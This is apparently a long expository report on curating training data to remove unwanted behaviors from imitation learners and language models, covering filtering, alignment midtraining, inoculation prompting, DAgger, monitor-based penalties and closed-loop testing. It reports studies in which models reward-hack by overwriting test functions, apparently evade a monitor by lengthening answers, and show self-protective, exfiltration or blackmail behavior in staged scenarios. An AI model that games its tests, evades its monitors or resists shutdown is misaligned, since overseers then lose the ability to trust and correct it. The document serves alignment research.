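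Researchers compared two ways of treating medical tokens in training. The first masked the tokens, as Zhang and colleagues masked mistakes in successful runs, so the model could read them but wasn't trained to predict them. The second also replaced them with a blank marker. The model that could still read the medical words needed only about a quarter as much fine-tuning as the other to recover the medical knowledge, so a model learns something even from text it never has to predict.

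A filter that scores well on a test set may not work well in training. Chen and colleagues tried several classifiers, and a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at separating harmful from harmless documents in a test set. When they added it to their pipeline as a second check, the trained model's accuracy on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. The test scores may have been misleading because the test documents were synthetic.

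A model can still use knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about the missing biology well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

### Why a disposition is harder to filter out

A filter can keep a model from learning how a particular virus spreads, because few documents contain the facts and the model can't work them out from the rest. Filtering can't block a disposition this way, because the model needs the same facts to behave well as to behave badly. For example, a model acting as a sales assistant needs only the two prices and what the customer wants, whether it pushes an expensive kettle or recommends the cheaper one, so removing a document wouldn't leave it unable to push the expensive one.

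O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction after comparing their results with attempts to filter toxic text. Models pretrained on less toxic text were sometimes less resistant to attacks after safety training than models pretrained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small set of documents but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. They haven't tested this hypothesis by filtering for both in the same model.

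Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. It probably only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic remarks, however, mostly consist of words the model has seen in harmless sentences, so a model that has seen little toxic text may not recognize them.

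Adding text also has opposite effects on knowledge and dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues mixed in documents containing false biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the weapons questions. For dispositions, the most detailed study found that adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

### Text about how AI behaves

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed in their training text about AI. For one model, they removed nearly all discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of the documents. For two others, they kept the original text and added synthetic stories, articles and papers, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a tempting choice. The AI took the aligned action in one model's added text and the misaligned action in the other's.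 They then asked each model to choose between two such actions. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Questions that the added documents covered | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-back questions are the fairer test, because the added documents included an average of about 2,800 for each question in the other set. The aligned documents helped on these questions too, and the misaligned ones made no difference. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect guessing as much as a learned tendency to misbehave.

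All the models went through identical SFT and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target.

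The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four points, while filtering alone lowered them by about one. Scores on some tests fell further. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 53% to 47% when the documents were added late in training, and on easy science questions it fell from 85% to 74% when they were included throughout. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these drops could be due to chance.

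Results from larger models give less reason for confidence. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, which it then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the documents had smaller effects in the expected direction. On most chat tests, it made little difference whether the model had read about good AI or bad AI, and both versions did at least as well as a model that had read neither. All three had about the same average scores on tasks where they acted as agents. OpenAI used no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how the documents would combine with it.

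The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment, and points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be instead of like a film villain. That fairly describes ordinary conversations, which post-training covers thoroughly. It's weaker evidence about situations that post-training left out, where a prior from pretraining would matter.

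### Stress-testing midtraining

Adding such documents between pretraining and fine-tuning is called alignment midtraining. Developers hope it will determine how the model behaves in cases their demonstrations miss. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can either hire the cheapest crew or follow a charter that never mentions cost and ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year.

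Their first experiment closely resembles the sales assistant. They midtrained a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew the charter favored was also the cheapest. When the charter and the price later favored different crews, the model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The demonstrations were equally ambiguous for both models, so the difference came from the midtraining documents.

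Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. By Bayes' rule, with a ratio of 18 for each example, 164 examples would have almost eliminated either motive. The real models moved in the predicted direction, but at least one kept much of its prior.

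The model that had mostly stopped following the charter still recited it in conversation and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

In the next experiment, every demonstration followed the charter when the price favored another crew, but the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. All the models learned those five, including a control model not previously trained on text about the charter. The table shows how often the models followed the other two.

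| | No charter documents | Charter documents in midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

Perfect demonstrations of most of the rules therefore did little to teach the rest, and training on 190 million tokens about the whole charter brought the better model only to about half. The documents contained many worked examples of the two missing clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with general descriptions of the same length, the gain was "reduced by a factor of 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for gemma27b". The wording leaves it unclear whether GLM lost about a quarter or about three-quarters of its gain, but both models did worse. Much of the gain apparently came from examples placed earlier in training rather than from principles.

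In a separate test with Python 4, an imaginary programming language, fine-tuning models on four of its rules made them less likely to follow four other rules they had only read about. Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then hired the cheapest crew.

These are toy tasks, mostly with one training run per setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods. They cite a more favorable result from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on documents about Claude's constitution improved its behavior in agent tests the training had not covered, and that the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. Midtraining can help, but a developer shouldn't count on it to replace a missing demonstration.

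### Measuring the prior

Before collecting demonstrations, a developer can measure how often each candidate base model shows the excluded behavior. A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions, so the tester writes the start of a conversation, with a few harmless exchanges as examples, and samples the assistant's next reply. With multiple-choice questions, the tester should also swap the order of the options, as Tice and colleagues did. It also helps to read some of the output, because replies that drift from the task make any measured rate hard to interpret. In Hu and colleagues' smallest model, 10% to 15% of the replies had this problem.

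Comparing low rates requires large samples. A tester needs about 500 tasks per model to have a four-in-five chance of clearly distinguishing a rate of 4.7% from one of 9.1%, as in the XL model.

The measurement shows which behaviors the model has before fine-tuning, but not which will remain afterwards. To find that out, the developer can train a second base model on the same demonstrations and compare the results. Baines and colleagues used a control model for this comparison. It received the same perfect demonstrations as the others, so its 19% on the missing clauses showed how much of the 53% came from the demonstrations and the original model alone. Google DeepMind compared Gemini and Olmo in the same way for negative emotion.

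If the behavior appears in both models, the demonstrations are the most likely source, although two base models trained on much the same web text may share a tendency toward it. If it appears in only one, the most likely source is that model's earlier training. That second inference can fail when another model wrote the demonstrations, because some traits pass only to a student that shares its teacher's base. Using demonstrations written by people or by an unrelated model avoids this problem. The two base models should also be about equally capable, since a weak model may avoid blackmail only because it didn't understand the emails.

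A developer who traces the behavior to the prior can switch to the other base or record demonstrations of situations where the wanted and unwanted dispositions lead to different actions, as in the cheap kettle example. In the trading experiment, 164 such demonstrations outweighed most of what the model had learned from 190 million tokens. Neither option requires repeating pretraining, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours for each of Tice and colleagues' small models. If reinforcement learning comes later, the developer should repeat the comparison after it, because a tendency hidden by SFT may return once training rewards it.

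## Correcting, masking and penalizing instead of deleting

A bad demonstration often contains something worth keeping. A clip of a rolling stop may also show the driver steering neatly around a parked van, and an answer that flatters the customer may still solve the customer's problem. Deleting the demonstration discards the useful part along with the fault and leaves no example of how to respond in that situation. Curators can instead keep the example and change its instruction or response, or train the model against the bad part.

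### Correcting the instruction

Many robot policies receive a written instruction along with the camera images. People sometimes label a recording with the wrong instruction, such as "place the mug" when the arm is picking it up. The motion is fine, but a robot that learns from the mislabeled recording will misunderstand the instruction. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (*Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, 2026) compared removing such recordings with correcting their labels. They gave a wrong instruction to 30% (about 378) of 1,260 demonstrations of simple tabletop tasks.

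Their software looks for these errors by comparing each recording with the 30 most similar ones and with the average recording for each task. It does this separately for each camera and for the robot's joint readings, and gives more weight to whichever source points clearly to one task. If the combined evidence favors a task other than the labeled one, the software flags the recording and proposes that task's instruction. On this dataset, the proposed instruction was right for 94.9% of the errors the software caught. The table gives the success rate of the robot policy after training.

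| Training data | Focus on object | Drive to it | Pick it up | Put it down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions left in | 95% | 85% | 65% | 50% | 73.8% |
| Flagged recordings removed | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% | 78.8% |
| Flagged recordings relabeled | 100% | 100% | 95% | 65% | 90.0% |

Removing the flagged recordings helped the robot learn what to do, but it also took away examples of how to move. Putting an object down takes fine control, and the robot did this worse with the recordings removed than with their errors left in. Relabeling the recordings corrected the instructions and kept all the examples of movement.

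Each average covers 80 trials. The 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows barely overlap, but the gain from removal alone could be chance. So could the differences on putting things down, where each figure is based on 20 trials. On a second dataset, relabeling raised success from 62.5% to 77.5%. With a rival method, whose proposed labels were right only 67.2% of the time, success was 60.0%, so inaccurate relabeling can do no better than leaving the errors alone. The software also needs a fixed list of tasks and a dataset in which most labels are already right.

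Each motion in this study was one the developer wanted the robot to perform under some instruction. An excluded behavior is harder to relabel because the developer doesn't want it under any instruction, but the developer can still write an instruction under which the behavior would be expected.

### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Developers can also keep flawed answers in the training data and change the prompts to ask for the flaw, which Anthropic calls inoculation prompting. For example, if some answers cheat by hard-coding the results that a test expects, the developer makes the prompts for those answers tell the model to hard-code the solution, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. In four supervised fine-tuning settings with flawed data, this reduced how much of the bad behavior the models learned without substantially reducing the abilities the developers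 wanted.

This may be because the size of a training step depends on how far the demonstrated response's probability is from 1. If the model gives a hard-coded answer a probability of 0.05 under an ordinary prompt and 0.8 when told to hard-code, the gap is 0.95 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Training on the same answer therefore changes the model much less when the prompt has already made that answer likely. Consistent with this, the instructions that drew the most bad behavior from the original model generally worked best as inoculation.

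Inoculation can help where deletion is impossible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* gives the example of a developer who wants a model to answer in French but whose training answers are all in capitalized French, so deleting the capitalized answers would leave no French to train on. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar test, in which models learned to write capitalized English from data that contained only capitalized Spanish. It also reports that one general instruction let a model learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, and gives some evidence that inoculation can block subliminal learning.

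Recontextualization changes the prompt between generating an answer and training on it. The developer generates answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, then trains on them as if the prompt had allowed cheating. This reverses the experiment in which honest answers written under a cheating prompt made GPT-4o-mini cheat more. But in the discussion *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a researcher who works with these prompts agreed that pairing a bad instruction with good behavior might simply teach a model to ignore its system prompt.

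Both methods require the developer to know the behavior well enough to describe it, which may be difficult for realistic faults. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* found that simple instructions failed on a dataset of more realistic cheating. The only instruction that eventually worked was based heavily on the prompt that had generated the dataset.

The benefit is also easy to overstate. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* explains that a model can tie what it learns to any fixed text in its training prompts. The model then seems less affected by the training when the test prompt lacks that text, whatever the text said. A fair comparison therefore needs a control model trained with a fixed but irrelevant instruction.

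If the model ties the bad behavior to the instruction, similar wording may still trigger it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that mixing in clean data can make this worse. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 970 examples of cheating with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, against 4.3% for the original model. They then replaced four-fifths of the cheating examples with the model's own ordinary answers under a normal prompt. With only 194 cheating examples left, the misaligned share rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the normal one.

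Clarke and colleagues suggest that the cheating in the first dataset could be due to either the type of task or the prompt, since the two always appeared together. The clean examples show the same type of task without cheating, which makes the prompt the more likely cause. They tested only small models and treat this explanation as a simplified hypothesis. Even so, curators can't assume that a batch of examples that proved harmless alone will stay harmless in the full mixture. They should test the model trained on the full mixture, using the inoculation prompt and others like it among the test prompts.

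### Correcting the learner's own runs

A new instruction can't help in a situation that nobody recorded. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a way to find such situations by letting the learner run into them. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, sharing control with the expert at first, and record the situations it reaches.
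3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

The advantage over plain cloning shows up in how mistakes add up. Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance at each step that the learner departs from the expert. A clone has learned to keep ε small only in situations the expert reaches. Its first mistake may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where every remaining step could go wrong. A first mistake at step 1 could spoil T steps, one at step 2 could spoil T − 1, and so on. Each has a probability of at most ε, so the total is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is no more than T²ε:

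extra cost of plain cloning ≤ T²ε

DAgger also trains on the situations the learner itself reaches, so ε now describes its accuracy there. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then:

extra cost after DAgger ≤ uTε + a term that shrinks with more rounds

For a 30-second drive at ten decisions a second, T is 300. If ε is 0.001 and u is 5, the limit is 90 for cloning and 1.5 plus the shrinking term for DAgger. These are worst-case limits, and a clone often does far better. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u is as large as T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. The situations the learner reaches may also be harder to learn, which would make ε larger.

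Step 3 is what helps with an excluded behavior. If a car rolls through a faded stop sign, the expert labels that moment with braking, so the data now includes a good response to that situation. The car also keeps encountering the faded signs it handles badly, whereas a curator searching the original recordings would have found nothing to correct.

The procedure depends on an expert who doesn't share the fault, since a commuter who rolls through stop signs would approve of the car doing the same. It also doesn't help if the expert brakes for something the car's sensors can't detect. Finally, it requires letting an unfinished policy act, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a public road.

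People also find it hard to say how far they would have turned a wheel they weren't holding, so robotics teams often use a version in which an operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The operator's part of the run becomes training data. The moments before the takeover need care, because training on them would teach the robot the mistake that led to it. This version also records only the faults that bother the operator enough to take over.

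Language-model developers use the same idea in on-policy distillation. A student model writes an answer and is trained to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next word. This corrects the errors the student actually makes, but it also passes on the teacher's habits.

### Who writes the replacements

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (July 2026) measured how the effects of training depend on which model writes the answers. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on one of two traits, either concern for animals or arguing against being shut down. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of every answer. Then either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen student itself rewrote the answers to make the reasons for the trait more explicit.

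GPT-4.1's rewrites taught both traits more strongly but lowered the student's accuracy more on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. In a follow-up, the untrained student scored 73% to 74%. Students trained on their own rewrites scored 67% and 69%, while those trained on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet-5 scored between 57% and 60%. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did no more damage than the student's own, so the writer's skill wasn't the problem. The damage was greater when the text was less probable under the student model. On 400 questions from MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, the choice of writer made no clear difference.

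The same trade-off appeared in a more serious case, an attempt to make Qwen3-32B less inclined to protect itself by training it on 9,963 answers in which Claude Opus reasoned from a philosophy of impermanence. The last column gives the average rate of harmful behavior in two staged scenarios, one about murder and one about exfiltration.

| Training data | GPQA accuracy | Harmful behavior |
|---|---|---|
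| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Opus's answers | 48% | 2–3% |
| Qwen's own answers on the same theme | 61% | 12% |
| Opus's answers, with the 5% of text most surprising to Qwen masked | 63% | 4% |
| Opus's answers mixed with Qwen's answers to unrelated prompts | 69% | 4% |
| Opus's answers first, Qwen's unrelated answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |

The fifth row is the best result in the table. It used only 2,956 of Qwen's own answers, less than a quarter of the mixture. Sonnet's answers to the same unrelated prompts did not restore the accuracy, so the extra data helped because the student had written it. Much of the lost accuracy came from questions where the model never gave a final answer, though it also got more of the other questions wrong.

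The order of training mattered even more than the writer. In the last row, harmless training after the correction brought the harmful behavior almost all the way back, from 4% to 41%. That row comes from a separate run and the scores were not all measured together, so small differences in the table mean little, but this increase is large. A developer who corrects a behavior and then fine-tunes for something else may undo the correction, even if the new data contains no bad examples.

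A replacement can also influence behavior in more situations if it states the rule it follows. In another of de la Fuente and Conmy's tests, a model trained on math answers with the result in a box used boxes for 10.3% of questions outside math. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate was 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence in the same place also raised the rate, to 62.5%, and they have no explanation for that. Still, adding a sentence to each answer is easy, and it may help in situations the replacements don't cover.

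### Screening and penalties

The remedies so far turn a bad example into a good one, or at least an expected one. Masking, which ROSS used on mistakes inside successful runs, leaves the bad passage in the model's context but doesn't train the model to produce it. A penalty goes further and trains the model not to produce it. Penalties are easiest to apply in reinforcement learning, where the developer scores the model's own attempts and can give bad ones lower scores.

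*Steering RL Training* (2025) compares penalties with screening, the nearest equivalent of deletion. Qwen3-4B solved programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that tested its program. After training with no intervention, it cheated this way in 79% of its test answers. The researchers then added a monitor that flagged suspected cheating. Screening left flagged attempts out of the training update, while a penalty lowered their reward. The table shows how much cheating remained across three runs per setting.

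| Monitor | Accuracy | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of cheating | 100% | About 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with errors added | 90% | 15% on average, all from one failed run | Less effective than the penalty |
| Probe reading the model's activations | About 80% | 0% | One run failed |
| Another language model as judge | About 50% | Still gave some protection | Two of three runs failed |

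The outcome depended on more than accuracy. The probe did better than a more accurate monitor, perhaps because it picked up an early sign of cheating. The judge was wrong about half the time, mostly because it flagged innocent answers, but it still caught 85% to 95% of the cheating.

Screening let some cheating through even with a perfect monitor. The model sometimes solved a problem correctly and overwrote the tests anyway. The monitor's definition of cheating didn't cover this, so these answers stayed in the training data and training kept rewarding the model for overwriting tests. Because overwriting tests is correlated with the cheating that was screened out, rewarding it brought that cheating back.

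Screening with an imperfect monitor also becomes less effective as cheating becomes more common. Suppose the model cheats in 90% of its attempts and the monitor catches 90% of those. Among the attempts that remain, 0.09 / 0.19, or 47%, are cheating. Unlike with a fixed dataset, the model trained on those attempts then generates the next batch, so the cheating the monitor missed can affect later training data too.

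A penalty can fail because it is too small. In the benchmark, a cheat that slipped past the monitor earned 3.5 points. A cheat that the monitor caught earned 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer. If the monitor catches a share r of the cheats, cheating earns on average:

3.5(1 − r) + 0.5r = 3.5 − 3r

This is more than 0.5 for any r below 1, so a model that can't solve the problem does better by cheating unless the monitor catches every cheat. At r = 0.9, cheating earns an average of 0.8. If a caught cheat earned −0.5 instead, the average would be 3.5 − 4r, and cheating would earn less than 0.5 once the monitor caught more than three-quarters of cheats. But a harsher penalty also does more harm when the monitor wrongly flags an honest answer. Even in these tests, penalties reduced coding accuracy by about 2.3 points more than screening with an equally accurate monitor did.

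The other danger, also raised in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, is that the model learns to evade the monitor. In one failed run, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge made many more mistakes. In runs where cheating became established, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end, but there were too few such runs to say that evasion caused the drop.

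The researchers tried inoculation prompting in the same benchmark, and it was unreliable. Some runs cheated little, while others learned to cheat almost completely.

These results concern reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new attempts for the monitor to check. In cloning, the demonstrations are fixed and can't adapt to a filter, so that kind of evasion isn't a risk. But penalizing bad demonstrations in cloning requires negative learning, which can ruin the model.

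### Removing demonstrations from a trained robot

A developer may discover the bad demonstrations only after training. They can then discard the policy and train again without those demonstrations, which is more thorough, or edit the policy's weights, which takes less compute. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, using a robot arm that moves a cup to a target. Of the arm's 130 demonstrations, 30 taught it to release the cup at the wrong point, which knocks things over.

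They tested three edits. Redirecting finds where the bad demonstrations begin to go wrong, looks up the actions taken from similar positions in the clean ones, and trains the policy on those actions. Fine-tuning continues training on the clean demonstrations. Gradient ascent trains the policy to predict the bad demonstrations less accurately. The table gives successes in 20 trials for a small policy trained from scratch and a large pretrained one.

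| | Small policy | Large pretrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 5 | 2 |
| Trained again on the 100 clean ones | 20 | 19 |
| Redirected | 18 | 17 |
| Fine-tuned on the clean ones | 9 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent on the bad ones | 7 | 8 |

Redirecting replaces the bad release with a better one after the policy has learned it, and it was the only edit that worked well on both policies. Gradient ascent makes the bad release less likely but doesn't supply a better one, and the large policy often set the cup down beside the target.

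The redirected policies still retained some of what they had learned from the bad demonstrations. Li and colleagues used a statistical test to distinguish a policy's training demonstrations from unseen ones by how well the policy predicted them. The test scored a perfect 1.0 on the redirected small policy, the same as before the edit, and 0.639 on policies that had never seen the bad demonstrations. Redirecting changed only 8.6% of the frames in the bad demonstrations, and the policy retained much of the rest. Even in the changed frames, its actions had moved only a quarter of the way toward those of a retrained policy.

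Whether this matters depends on why the developer wanted to remove the demonstrations. If a person has withdrawn consent for their recordings, the edit has failed. If the aim is to stop the robot knocking things over, 18 successes out of 20 are encouraging. But the original policy also succeeded from certain cup positions, so a short test can miss the fault. The team also tested one policy after another instead of alternating them, so changes in the setup over time could have affected the comparison.

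Redirecting requires bad demonstrations that start out like good ones. In a simulated task where the bad demonstrations aimed at the wrong goal from the beginning, only 3.65% of the frames qualified, below the 5% minimum Li and colleagues had set in advance. Other edits can be much worse, and in a separate simulated comparison, 13 of 14 methods cut the robot's success rate by at least 68%.

Deleting the bad demonstrations and retraining worked almost perfectly here. The team knew exactly which 30 demonstrations were bad. The other 100 showed the correct release in the same task, so they served as replacements. Google DeepMind had no such examples left when it dropped Gemini's answers about dates. Nothing besides the 30 bad demonstrations taught the robot to release the cup in the wrong place, and the retrained policies started from weights that had never been trained on them. A developer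 can check for these conditions before paying for a new training run.

### Finding the examples worth changing

Correcting examples costs more than deleting them, so a curator needs to know which ones matter. CUPID, the robotics method mentioned earlier, ranks demonstrations with an influence function:

influence of demonstration i ≈ −∇J · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

Here J is the policy's average score when it acts, and ℓᵢ is its loss on demonstration i. ∇ is the change in the policy's weights that raises a quantity fastest, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. If the result is positive, counting the demonstration slightly more in training should raise the score. The developer estimates ∇J from the policy's own runs by crediting the actions in the successful ones.

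To look for the source of an excluded behavior, a developer could replace success in J with the absence of that behavior. This works only if some of the runs contain the behavior. If the policy shows it in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include no cases, leaving no data for the estimate. A related method, DataMIL, uses datamodels, which predict a policy's performance from the set of examples it trained on. Li and colleagues point out that such methods identify which data mattered, but that a developer still has to establish whether the effect of those data is gone.

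Deliberate contamination is easy to find. When Li and colleagues ranked the demonstrations in one simulated dataset by a score based on the loss, the top 60 were all contaminated. Traits spread thinly over a language model's training data are harder to find. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* that asking a language model to read the examples can work when the behavior is obvious in them, but works much less well when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. Their method, GradDiff, identifies a hidden trait without a prior description of it. They tested it on datasets with a known planted trait.

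How the developer treats the chosen examples may matter more than how they were ranked. In Luo and colleagues' refusal tests, rewriting the examples that influence functions selected helped, but deleting them had little benefit.

### The remedies side by side

| Method | What it requires | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | A sound action and a correct instruction for it | Holk and colleagues: success rose from 73.8% to 90.0%, against 78.8% after removal | Wrong labels can cancel the gain |
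| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that describes the fault | Anthropic: less bad behavior in four SFT settings | The fault can return under similar prompts |
| Recontextualization | Control over both the generating and the training prompt | The reverse change of prompt increased cheating in GPT-4o-mini | May teach the model to ignore instructions |
| DAgger | An expert without the fault, and a safe place for the learner to act | Ross, Gordon and Bagnell: the error limit grows with T instead of T² when mistakes are recoverable | The expert's own habits and extra information |
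| Replacing answers | A writer without the fault | Google DeepMind: removed date doubt that survived deletion | Another model's text can lower accuracy, and later training can undo the correction |
| Masking | A reviewer who can mark the bad passages | Zhang and colleagues: 3.7 points over the same runs unmasked, in a mixed model | Hardly tested on cheating |
| Screening | A monitor that also catches related behavior | *Steering RL Training*: cheating fell from 79% to 0.9% with a perfect monitor | Missed cases multiply as training continues |
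| Penalties | A monitor with high recall, and a large enough penalty | *Steering RL Training*: 0% with a probe that was about 80% accurate | Lost ability, and possible evasion of the monitor |
| Retraining without the bad examples | Knowing which they are, and good examples of the same situations | Li and colleagues: 20 successes out of 20, up from 5 | Fails when the remaining data carries the behavior |
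| Redirecting a trained policy | Bad demonstrations that begin like good ones | Li and colleagues: 18 out of 20 | Leaves detectable traces of the removed data |
| Influence-based selection | Runs in which the behavior occurs, or a score that stands in for it | Luo and colleagues: rewriting the selected answers raised safety from 79.2% to 88.0% | Little effect if the developer only deletes what it finds |

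## Testing whether the behavior is gone

After applying one of these remedies, a developer still has to check whether it worked. This takes six steps: testing the model itself, letting it act, testing it in situations where deletion left no demonstrations, comparing it with controls, counting results over enough runs, and tracing any remaining behavior to its source.

### Start with the model

Searching the training data can reveal behavior that a filter missed, but finding nothing doesn't establish that the trained model won't show it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1. Its training data included about 250 answers that correctly rejected the false premise of a question, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. A search of those answers for false denials would have found none, yet the trained model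 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

The developer should test the version people will use, with its usual system prompt and after every later stage of training, since later training can bring a behavior back.

### Let the model act

The easiest way to test an imitator is to compare its predictions with demonstrations held out of its training. Driving researchers call this an open-loop test because, unlike in a closed-loop test, the model's actions don't affect what it faces next.

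A policy can do very well in an open-loop test and still fail on the road. Suppose a 20-second clip, recorded at ten frames a second, includes one second in which the driver brings a rolling car to a stop. A policy that keeps rolling in those ten frames but matches the driver in the other 190 is 95% accurate on the clip. If one clip in 50 contains a stop sign and the policy is perfect on the rest, it rolls through every stop sign with an overall accuracy of 99.9%.

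Whatever the policy predicts, the next frame of the recording shows the car where the human driver put it, so the policy never has to deal with the results of a mistake, such as being halfway across the junction. Testing on recordings also inflates the scores of policies with the copycat problem, which mostly repeat the last action. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a small network that matched the best open-loop results on a standard benchmark using only the car's speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

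They also collected published results for seven driving systems. The open-loop error is the distance between the predicted and recorded paths. The closed-loop score comes from a simulator and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

| System | Open-loop error (lower is better) | Closed-loop driving score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.8 |
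| VAD | 0.91 | 39.4 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.9 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.9 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.6 |

UniAD had the lowest error and the second-lowest driving score. The rank correlation was −0.36, which is in the expected direction, but with only seven systems it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, scores four seconds of planned driving for safety and progress. Across eight systems, its main score correlated at 0.90 with the closed-loop score. But SafeDrive, which avoided collisions best, fell from third to fifth in closed loop because it drove too cautiously. Wang and colleagues suggest that slight slowness that is harmless over four seconds can make a car miss a green light and eventually run out of time. The systems also differed in their sensors and networks, and a single system's closed-loop score can vary by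 about five points between runs.

NAVSIM's extended score doesn't penalize a planned path for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke it too. That may be sensible when a parked van forces everyone over the line, but it also hides the bad habits a model learned from its demonstrators.

Open-loop tests still have some use. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that scored the same models in open and closed loop, VAD did best in open loop and UniAD in closed loop, but the model with the largest open-loop error also did worst in closed loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores only as supporting evidence, because they can't measure accumulating errors or recovery from them. Simulators also have faults, so *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends pairing a closed-loop test with at least one measure based on real recordings.

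A closed-loop driving score is also too coarse to detect a single habit. Under one common protocol, running a red light and driving too slowly each multiply the score by 0.70, so the score alone can't show which one happened. The tester should count how often the excluded behavior occurs.

A closed-loop test of a tool-using language model runs the model's tool calls and shows it the results. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, this kind of test distinguished an inherited habit of deleting things from a habit of acting immediately.

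### Situations that deletion emptied

Curators should keep the examples they delete, because they are the best source of test cases. A tester can take the situation from each one, vary the details and see what the model does. It helps to measure how severe the behavior is as well as how often it occurs. A car that used to roll past a stop sign at 8 mph and now does so at 2 mph has improved, but it still doesn't stop. The tester should also try related behaviors, such as turning right at a red light without stopping.

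General tests can miss a behavior that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. Mentioning boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip raised the rate from zero to 8.7%.

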